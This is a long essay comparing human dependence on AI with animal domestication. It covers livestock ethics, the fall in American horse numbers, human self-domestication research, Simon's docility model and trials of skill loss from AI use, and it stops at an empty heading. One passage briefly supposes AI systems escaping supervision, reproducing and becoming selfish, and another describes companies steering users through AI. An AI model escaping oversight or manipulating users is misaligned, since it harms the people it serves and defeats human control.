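In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argued that domestication benefited the animals. In his account, the tamer wolves and wild sheep stayed near human settlements, where they found food and some protection from predators, and they left more descendants than those that kept away. Nobody had planned to capture them. He used "chose" in his subtitle, *Why Animals Chose Domestication*, to mean this evolutionary success, not a conscious decision. He concluded that people who see livestock farming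 as simple exploitation have misunderstood it.

The fate of domesticated animals' wild relatives seems to support him. *Humanity's Best Friend*, a review of research on dogs, notes that the wild ancestors of cattle, horses and dromedary camels have died out and that grey wolves have lost about a third of their range. Our World in Data estimates that the mass of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years.

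But people caused much of that decline. They killed wolves partly to protect sheep, so comparing sheep with wolves credits domestication with sparing sheep a danger that keeping sheep helped create. As with Jeon's amoebae, those outside the partnership today are a poor guide to life before it began. Budiansky gives strong evidence for why tameness spread, but his evidence on whether the animals are better off is weak.

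The older version of the argument is that farming benefits animals by bringing them into existence. In 1896 the English critic Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," because without that demand there would be hardly any pigs. Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals, replied in an essay called *Logic of the Larder*. He argued that a living creature can be glad to be alive, but that it makes no sense to say a creature that never exists has missed something. Breeding a pig therefore does it no favour. Salt added that slave-breeders could use the same excuse.

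Salt's slavery example is the stronger of his two points. Even if existence is a benefit, giving someone a life doesn't entitle the giver to treat them however he likes. Salt's logical point is more disputable. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can be good for them, even if it is not better for them than never existing. If he is right, causing someone to exist can also be bad for them, and Stephen's argument works only for pigs whose lives go well.

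Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan (2005) argued that many animals on modern farms probably have lives not worth living, and that the land that feeds livestock could support many wild animals instead. Their first claim depends on a judgement about how good a life must be to be worth living, which can't be derived from gait scores. Comparisons between species also depend on whether we count animals or years lived. A dog's 12.5-year life is as long as the combined lives of more than 100 broilers killed at six weeks, and it is far from obvious that the broilers have had 100 times the benefit.

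Some writers describe domestication as a contract in which animals give meat, milk or work in return for food and protection. The philosopher Clare Palmer objected in 1997 that the parties to a contract must be able to understand and refuse it, and that domesticated animals can do neither. Many also could not survive in the wild if they left, and people can change the terms whenever they like.

Bernard Rollin, who defended a version of the contract, thought people had changed its terms. He argued that a farmer on a traditional farm did well only if the animals did, because sick or crowded animals died. Antibiotics and vaccines then let farmers keep animals profitably in conditions that would once have killed them. Rollin overstated how well traditional farms treated their animals, since many were neglected. But he was right that the farmer's need for healthy stock protected the others more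 than any promise did.

### The American horse

Farm horses in the United States lost even that protection. The Department of Agriculture estimated the number of horses and mules on farms every January and also kept figures for tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 | 0.03 |
| 1920 | 25.7 | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
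| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The fall was 88% in 45 years. The figures leave out horses in cities, which cars and lorries were replacing over the same period.

Deng Siyuan retells this history in an essay for the Chinese science outlet Guokr, which Huxiu republished in 2026 as *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI domesticating people the next episode of people domesticating dogs?"). Horse numbers rose in the age of steam because railways created more short trips to and from stations. The internal combustion engine could make those trips too. Deng credits the economist Wassily Leontief with the lesson that one technology can raise demand for a worker for decades before a later one removes it.

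A horse could become unprofitable to keep even if it worked as well as before. Suppose its feed costs $100 a year and people pay $150 for its hauling. If a tractor can do the same hauling for $60, competition pushes the price down towards $60, and the horse's hauling no longer covers the cost of its feed.

The number of horses fell by 88%, an average of about 4.7% a year. If horses live for about 20 years, roughly 5% of a herd dies of age or illness annually, so farmers could have produced almost the whole decline just by breeding very few foals, although owners did send many horses to slaughter. By Salt's reasoning, the foals that were never born lost nothing. Owners did harm the horses they killed or neglected once they were no longer useful, while others escaped a hard working life.

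Horse numbers later rose again as people found other uses for the animals. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had about 6.7 million horses in 2023, most of them for riding, racing and showing. Its survey covers horses both on and off farms, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts.

### People as pets

A social media post that spread widely in 2026 made the comparison optimistically. As the Huxiu essay quotes it, dogs stumbled on their equivalent of superintelligence 20,000 years ago and now live among wonders they cannot understand, cared for by beings whose thoughts they cannot follow. According to the post, there are about a billion dogs, mostly happy and hardly any with a job.

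The comparison with domesticated animals goes back at least to 1863, when Butler used horses and dogs. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* recalls that Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected people to become to robots what dogs are to humans. The economist Tyler Cowen made a fuller case in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023). He wrote that dogs already get a superior intelligence to spend money on toys and surgery for them because they evolved alongside people and made people fond of them.

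The post's figure of a billion dogs is at the top of the range of estimates, and only a minority of dogs have someone looking after their every need. The pups of West Bengal are a poor reason to expect that superintelligence would treat people well. Cowen's explanation also raises a difficulty, because dogs and people had thousands of years to adjust to each other, while AI lineages have no comparable history of caring for people.

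Even a well-kept pet gives up much of its control over how it lives. In *The place of humans in machine society*, Klee describes a dog called Jasper whose world has doorknobs made for hands and food in dog-proof containers. Even if Jasper became cleverer or stronger, he could not take a greater part in running that world. A health check would not detect this lack of control, which may matter more to people than to dogs.

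According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the economics writer Noah Smith has suggested that people may end up as AI's pets. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) explains that the weaker party is usually the pet because people keep animals they can train and restrain. When his rabbit bit his finger by accident, he needed only a plaster, but a tiger would have killed him. He writes that we will all be "sleeping next to a tiger" when AI is more intelligent than its owners.

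Boudry rejects the pet suggestion. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. So far people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, so he considers AI the domesticated party. In *What Does AI Want?*, he also argues that present systems have no drives of their own and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything.

If Boudry is right, AI has no wish to keep pets or to care for people. But the keeper could be a company or government that uses AI systems to get what it wants from people, and those systems wouldn't need any desires. Boudry also accepts that AI systems could one day escape and reproduce without supervision, and that selection might then make them selfish.

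Deng's essay considers worse positions than the dog's. Pigs are intelligent, but people tend to play down the intelligence of animals they plan to eat. In experiments by the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian, people who read that an animal was going to slaughter rated its intelligence and feeling lower than people who read that it would stay on the farm. Deng thinks a superintelligence could dismiss human minds just as conveniently. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* draws the same parallel in a campaign against using animals. Road builders want nothing from wild animals and destroy their nests without ill will.

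### What the keeper wants

The animals' numbers and welfare depended mostly on what people wanted from them and whether anything else could supply it. Someone who wants a dog's company will usually notice if the dog is miserable. A chicken farmer loses money on a dead bird, but a lame one that reaches slaughter weight sells for nearly as much as a healthy one. The owner of a working horse needs it fit, unless replacing it costs less than rest and treatment. A substitute mostly affects how many animals people keep, but it may also improve the lives of those that remain, as it did for horses that went from ploughing to weekend riding.

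Intelligence matters less than one might expect. Pigs are about as clever as dogs and live far worse, because people want bacon from them.

The worrying cases for people under AI are those in which someone profits from them without needing them to live well. A company that earns money from the hours users spend with a chatbot needs them to come back, and lonely users may come back more than contented ones. An employer who needs skilled work has more reason to keep people healthy, but only until an AI system does the work for less. People would be in the position of pets only if AI, or whoever controls it, valued their company or happiness for its own sake.

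Horses also never owned the tractors that replaced them, whereas people own the AI systems. Even if their work lost its value, people could live well on the income from these systems, provided that enough of them owned a share or could tax those who did.

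## Breeding experiments, skeletons and genes: human self-domestication

Domesticated animals are mostly calmer than their wild relatives. Some biologists think people became calmer too, because human communities punished or avoided their most violent members. They call this self-domestication, since no other species managed the process. If it happened, people have already evolved to suit a social environment they created, and AI is now part of that environment.

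The anthropologist Franz Boas was the first to call humans self-domesticated, according to Richard Wrangham's *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. Biologists often dismissed the idea because nobody had said clearly what would count as domestication in humans or what could have caused it.

### Selection against violent men

Reactive aggression is an angry response to a threat or provocation, such as a punch thrown in an argument, while proactive aggression is planned, like an ambush. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, argues that selection has acted against reactive aggression in humans for about 300,000 years. Humans fight within their own groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos, though humans remain very capable of planned killing.

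In most primates that live in mixed groups, the best fighter gets more than his share of food and mates. Any explanation of human self-domestication therefore has to account for what stopped such males from leaving the most offspring. Wrangham considers nine proposals and finds that most fail on this point. Even if women preferred gentle men, a violent man could still force them to mate, as male chimpanzees do. If nobody would hunt with him, he could take what the others caught. Weapons would have made him easier to kill, but throwable spears are at least 400,000 years old, and other human species used them without becoming self-domesticated.

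Wrangham's own answer is language, which meant that men who would each have lost a fight with a bully could agree to kill him and pick a moment when he couldn't fight back. Such killings would remove hot-tempered men but leave planned violence as useful as ever. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent, and bullies were common victims. But the practice tends to disappear quickly, so records are sparse and nobody knows how many men such communities killed. The argument also depends on Neanderthals having had much weaker language than our ancestors, which researchers still dispute.

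Other versions of the hypothesis rely less on killing. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, quote Brian Hare's 2017 claim that selection for friendliness within the group dominated late human evolution. *Human Social Evolution* weighs self-domestication against selection for self-control. Wrangham doubts that self-control was the cause, because a dominant male with excellent self-control would still gain by attacking his challengers.

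*Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* points out that "self-domestication" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because nobody deliberately bred people for calmness. Even in Wrangham's account, the people who carried out each execution only wanted to get rid of one man.

### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to find out what selection for tameness alone does to an animal. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox) from Soviet fur farms. Each year he and Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment, tested how the foxes reacted to a hand in the cage and bred roughly the tamest tenth.

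By the sixth generation, a few foxes licked people's hands, wagged their tails when people arrived and whined when people left. Trut writes in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that these "elite" foxes made up 2% of that generation and later about 70% of the population. By the fifteenth generation, the foxes' stress hormones had fallen to about half the usual level. To check that the pups weren't just learning from their mothers, Trut moved embryos between tame and aggressive females, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

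The fox experiment is strong evidence that selection can change temperament within a few generations. It became famous for the claim that some tame foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails, white patches and shorter snouts, although nobody had selected for these traits. Many domesticated mammals have similar traits, known together as the domestication syndrome. If selection for tameness produces them as side effects, similar traits in human skeletons could be a sign that people had become tamer.

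Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, showed that the foxes were a poor test of this. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and selected them for unusual coats. Some of the Canadian foxes were already friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears. The team also collected published figures on how common each trait was in Belyaev's selected foxes and in unselected ones.

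| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Present earlier on Canadian farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails were clearly more common in the selected foxes, but chance could explain even this difference, because both populations descend from a small number of animals. If tameness and these traits share a cause, the tamest foxes should be the most likely to have them, but nobody has shown this.

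Domestication syndrome is also poorly defined. Lord and colleagues compared ten published lists of its traits and found that no trait was on all ten, though coat colour was on eight. They then looked for traits that spread when selection for tameness began, were more common in the selected population and were associated with tameness in individual animals. They found no species in which the evidence met all three conditions.

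The reply *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls these conditions too restrictive, because they exclude traits that nearly all domesticated animals share. Many traits failed to meet them only because nobody had collected the data, so the syndrome could still be real. But until biologists know which traits tameness produces, a short face is weak evidence that an individual was tame.

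### Skulls and brains

Robert Cieri and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of self-domestication by comparing 13 human skulls more than 80,000 years old with 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago and 1,367 from recent people. The later skulls had smaller brow ridges and shorter faces. Testosterone affects how both develop, so the group inferred that later people had less of it, or responded to it less, and were more tolerant of one another. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior* reports that the change appears in the fossil record alongside an increase in cultural artefacts. This fits the idea that tolerant people cooperate and learn from each other more.

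Thirteen skulls are very few for such a long period, and faces could have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. The dates are also a problem, because Wrangham sees the first signs of self-domestication in skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces and small teeth. A gradual change could fit both dates, but then skulls of almost any age could fit the hypothesis. Cieri's group suggested that denser populations made tolerance more valuable, but Wrangham cites genetic evidence suggesting that the population was shrinking for most of the past 200,000 years.

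Brain size is even weaker evidence of self-domestication. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge and made decisions in groups, as ants do. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century and only 23 from the period around the proposed decrease. They reanalysed the data and found no decrease. DeSilva's group defended its conclusion in 2023, and the dispute continues.

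A decrease that recent would in any case be far too late to mark the start of the process Wrangham describes. Animals can also become tame without their brains shrinking, as Belyaev's selected foxes did. Among the domesticated species that Lord and colleagues reviewed, there was good evidence of a decrease in brain size relative to body size only for pigs.

### BAZ1B and the neural crest

In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the traits of the syndrome share a common cause: fewer neural crest cells in the embryo. These cells form along the back of an early embryo and then travel through it. They help to build the face and teeth, the pigment cells of the skin and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If selection for tameness favoured animals with fewer of these cells, their smaller adrenal glands would make them calmer, and they would get shorter faces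 and white patches as a side effect.

Matteo Zanella and colleagues (2019) tested part of this idea in human cells. They studied BAZ1B, one of about 28 genes that people with Williams syndrome are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. These people have distinctive faces and tend to be unusually friendly to strangers. The team grew neural crest cells from people with the syndrome, from people with an extra copy of the same stretch of DNA and from people with neither. Reducing BAZ1B's activity made the cells migrate less well and changed the activity of many other genes. Those genes also had a disproportionate number of the DNA changes that separate modern humans from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group.

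The cell experiments are good evidence that BAZ1B affects how the face develops, but much weaker evidence that it affects temperament. Williams syndrome involves many other genes, and being friendly to strangers is not the same as being slow to anger. The comparison with extinct humans also relied on only a few ancient genomes.

The neural crest explanation is contested. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) attributes the shared traits to changes in animals' reproduction when they live with people, such as reduced competition between males. If that is right, smaller human faces might still reflect less fighting between men, but BAZ1B would no longer be evidence for it. Wrangham accepts that the human traits could have evolved separately for unrelated reasons.

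None of the three lines of evidence is strong, and they are not independent, since the skulls and the gene are evidence of tameness only if the syndrome is real. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* makes the more modest and defensible claim that people build their own social environments, sometimes in ways that select against aggression, whether or not Wrangham is right about the details.

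### Simon's model of docility

Someone with low reactive aggression rarely loses their temper but can still refuse an order. In Wrangham's account, weaker men joined forces against anyone who tried to rule them, so selection favoured calmness without favouring submissiveness. The more relevant trait for AI is what Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, called docility in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), a readiness to accept advice and instruction from other people without checking it all.

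Docility usually pays, because nobody has time to find out personally which mushrooms are poisonous. But people who can't check every instruction will also follow some that cost them something and benefit others, such as an instruction to fight for their country. Simon described this cost as a tax on docility. Suppose docility adds *d* to a person's expected number of children and the tax takes away *c*. If everyone also gains *g* from the sacrifices that docile people make, and *X* is what a person would have without any of this, then

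fitness of a docile person = *X* + *g* + *d* − *c*

fitness of anyone else = *X* + *g*.

Docility spreads whenever *d*, the number of children it adds, is greater than *c*, the number lost to the tax. If people would otherwise have 2 children, and docility adds 0.5 while the tax takes away 0.2, docile people have 0.3 more children than the rest. Selection would still favor docility at any tax below 0.5.

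A person who accepted the useful instructions and ignored the ones that harmed them would do better still. Simon replied that people often can't tell the two apart, and that working it out would use up much of what they gained by being docile. AI could make this easier, since a second system could check the first one's advice with little effort. But a system that knows its user well could also make a harmful suggestion harder to recognise.

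In Simon's model, the tax benefits other members of the society. A company that slipped self-serving suggestions into its AI's advice would keep that benefit for itself, so *g* would disappear. But *g* is the same for everyone, so its loss doesn't affect which people have more children. Docility would keep spreading as long as *d* exceeded *c*, even if the whole population ended up worse off.

Selection also limits the tax on people only where it reduces how many children they have. A company could take users' money, time or independence indefinitely if the users still had as many children. Users would need some other protection, such as the ability to switch to a rival, which is a form of partner choice.

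Researchers have begun to measure how far people defer to AI, but not whether those who defer have more children. *The Selfish Machine* notes that developers can also select the AI systems themselves for docility.

### Brooks on mating, attachment and aggression

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, has asked how everyday AI might affect who has children. His paper, which Neuroscience News summarises in *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, leaves aside extinction and enslavement and looks at dating apps, virtual friends and criminal justice. His model is the accidental selection that began to turn wolves into dogs. In an essay republished by Worldcrunch, he writes that people chased away or killed the more reactive wolves. A dating app could unintentionally have a similar effect if it showed some kinds of people to fewer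 possible partners.

Virtual friends could affect human attachment. Brooks points out that people treat these programs as if they had feelings, because people evolved to socialise only with each other. He suggests that their descendants might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or feel less lonely without human company. He also thinks AI that captures attention too well could turn from a mutualist into a parasite, in which case selection might favour people who can resist it.

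His work on aggression starts from the idea that young men with poor prospects of finding a partner tend to take more risks to gain status. His Quillette article *Involuntarily Celibate* (2022) describes a study of tweets that used the vocabulary of incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. The tweets came mostly from parts of the United States with high income inequality, small pay gaps between the sexes and more men than women. The study found only a correlation, and it measured angry tweets rather than violence. Incels do not seem especially violent as a group, perhaps because pornography and other virtual substitutes pacify some of them.

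AI companions might pacify such men too, which would reduce aggression without any genetic change. But if men content with an AI companion had fewer children, selection would favour men whom a companion did not satisfy, and those men might be as aggressive as men are now, or more so. The closest parallel to the executions Wrangham describes would be AI that influenced which people courts imprison during their reproductive years.

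Brooks calls much of this speculation. He also predicts that human brains will continue to shrink as AI takes over more of what people once had to remember, but Villmoare and Grabowski deny that brains have been shrinking. Brooks expects the genetic effects of AI to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and culture.

### How fast selection could work

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of the speed. It states that

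change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

Heritability here is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The selection differential is the difference between the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average across their whole generation. The selection differential and the resulting change can both be measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary.

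Suppose docility has a heritability of 0.4, and AI gives docile people a small advantage that produces a selection differential of 0.05 standard deviations. Average docility then rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years at 28 years each, and would make the average person more docile than about five-sixths of people are today.

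Even this slow change needs a noticeable difference in family size. If people have two children on average, the more docile half of the population would need to average about 2.13 and the other half 1.87. The table applies the same heritability to three other cases. Its figures for people are invented for illustration.

| Who has more children | Selection differential | Change per generation | Time to change by one standard deviation |
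|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tamest 10% of foxes breed | 1.75 | 0.70 | Less than two years |
| The docile half of people have 3.25 children, the rest 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 140 years |
| The docile half have 2.13 children, the rest 1.87 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,400 years |
| Communities kill the most aggressive 1% of men before they have children | 0.013 | 0.005 | About 5,200 years |

The last row shows that Wrangham's hypothesis doesn't need many executions. Real communities would have killed some men who already had children and some who were not especially aggressive, so the change would have been slower, but 300,000 years is still enough time.

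The calculation probably overstates AI's genetic effect on people. It assumes that the same kind of person keeps the advantage for 50 generations, but AI products change every few months and could reward deference in one decade and independence in the next. Even the extreme case in the second row, which no one has observed, would take 140 years, so if people become noticeably more docile within the next few decades, the cause will be learning or institutional requirements rather than genetic change.

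### What learned and institutional change would look like

Learned docility would appear within a single lifetime. If researchers randomly assigned some people an AI assistant, those people would check advice less often after a year than they had before, and less often than people without one. Identical twins who used AI differently would come to differ in how often they checked advice despite having the same genes, although a twin who was already more deferential might have chosen to use AI more. Children could learn the habit from their parents, so a family resemblance would not show that genes were responsible.

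If institutional rules caused a change in behavior, the behavior would change again when the rules did. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to write an explanation whenever they overrule its AI system. Doctors would overrule the system less often after joining that hospital, and more often again after leaving for one without the rule. Researchers could compare hospitals that adopted the rule in different years. If doctors kept deferring to the system after their hospital dropped the rule, they had probably also learned a habit of deferring.

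A genetic change would be much harder to find. Researchers would have to show that DNA variants linked to docility were becoming more common, and that people who carried them were having more children because of AI. If docility changed by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, they would need to test about 39,000 people in each of two generations to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, schooling or the AI systems the younger generation grew up with could easily have caused it.

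## Trials and usage data on people who rely on AI

Any genetic effect of AI would take centuries to appear, but an effect on learned skills could appear within weeks. Researchers can look for an effect on skills by testing AI users without AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill through lack of practice, from never-skilling, in which beginners never learn it. Either can explain a poor result. Most trials have tested beginners, so they measure how much people learn with AI rather than how much they forget.

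### Doctors who already had the skill

Some doctors who examine the bowel with a camera now use AI software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had just introduced such software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

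Missing that many adenomas would put patients at risk, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the rate may vary with the season. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors had lost skills to AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills to AI.

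Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This is a rougher measure than counting adenomas, because the doctor judges the size by eye and no laboratory confirms what the growth is.

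| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from its starting results, once the team adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors had got worse, five had improved and two had stayed about the same.

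The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary, but the Norwegian doctors may never have had a loss to recover from. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have come to rely on it. The results are also uncertain enough that this group's detection rate could still have fallen by about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Beginners also normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss.

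The simplest way to find out whether the skill comes back would be to switch off the software at centres where detection had fallen and keep measuring their detection rates.

### Students and programmers who were still learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them the answers, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI. The lessons covered about 15% of the year's curriculum in three grades, according to an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

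During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, while the hint group did about as well as those students. The hints prevented the harm, but the hint group's large improvement in practice brought no clear gain on the exam.

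In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, all the programmers took a quiz on the library without using AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27 and had not worked significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

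In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A trial without such checks could easily underestimate the effect of AI, because people in both groups would be using it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a loss after an even shorter time. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI and then three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it,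 so a larger share of the weak students remained in the AI group.

A second experiment excluded some people based on a test they took before the practice, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group also skipped 10% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI had disappeared without warning, and nobody was paid for correct answers, so some people may have been annoyed rather than less able. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions, so the AI group had mostly just missed some practice.

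### Trials that found gains

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI. Those students did better on a test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, on another a week later. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

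The time limit may explain why this result differs from the others. All the students had 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In the fraction experiments, copying an answer only let participants finish sooner. AI seems more likely to help people learn when they spend the time it saves on the same subject.

The table compares the randomised trials described so far with one from a university course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026). Students who got AI first did better than their classmates on homework but not on the next midterm exam.

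| Trial | People | Time with AI | Test without AI | AI group compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | Part of a 90-minute session | Same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Same trial | Part of a 90-minute session | Same session | About the same |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | Same session | About 4 points lower out of 27 |
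| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | About 10 minutes | Same session | 71% correct, compared with 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | Same session | 63.5% correct, compared with 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same trial | Up to 35 minutes | One week later | 53.9% correct, compared with 50.0% |
| Proof course | 153 | Two homework assignments | Next midterm | 70.0 points, compared with 71.5, which could be chance |

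These trials randomly assigned access to AI, so they are good evidence about its effects. But they cover minutes or weeks, and provide little evidence about people who use AI every day for years.

Other trials also found gains or no loss. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British science students who revised with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, only 644 of the 929 students took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal gains from AI and human tutors in preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, but it had no group that practised alone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest benefit for less educated adults. Participants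 took the test immediately afterwards, on the same problem they had just worked on.

A worker can also do better with AI without learning or losing anything. *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 487 management consultants got ChatGPT and some training for data science tasks outside their expertise. They outscored the comparison group on all three tasks, and a firm that judged them by their output would have thought they had learned the skill, but a test without the tool showed no sign that they had.

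### Answers or explanations

In several of these trials, people who asked AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, those who asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems, almost the same as people without AI, while those who mainly asked for answers solved 65%. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, compared with 39% for the four who had AI write all their code.

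This evidence is weaker than the trials' main results because people chose how to use AI. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. The groups can also be tiny. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, but there were probably fewer than ten such students. The best evidence that the kind of help matters comes from Bastani and colleagues, who randomly assigned the hints and the ordinary chatbot.

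### Losses over months and years

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed students for much longer than these trials and found large losses. The researchers used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county. In June 2025 the students reported when they had started to use AI. The researchers then compared how each AI user's marks changed after they started with how marks changed among students who never did.

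After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24% and 18%, though the full loss took about two years to appear. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it, who made up roughly 80% of AI users. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

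If these figures are right, short trials badly underestimate the harm. But the method works only if both groups' marks would have changed in the same way without AI. A student who was losing interest in school might start using AI for homework, and their marks would have dropped anyway. The two-year figures are the least certain because anyone with two years of use by June 2025 must have started by mid-2023, when very few students in the county used AI, so those early users may have been unusual.

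The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Strömberg and colleagues report a loss of 1.4 standard deviations in monthly exams, which would take an average student down to about the 8th percentile. They explain that averaging marks over many subjects makes the figure look about twice as large as it would for a single subject, but even half of it would be a very large effect for a homework tool.

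Results from other large datasets are less dramatic. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, studied 138,386 students and found only small effects on grades, and these estimates depended on how they adjusted for the pandemic. This is weak evidence that students learned as much as before, because AI can raise a student's grade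 even when the student learns less.

Relying on AI may affect experts differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records looked as if AI had done the work improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for major contests. The records can't prove who used AI, and those contests may have selected people who used it well.

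### What people do when AI is unavailable

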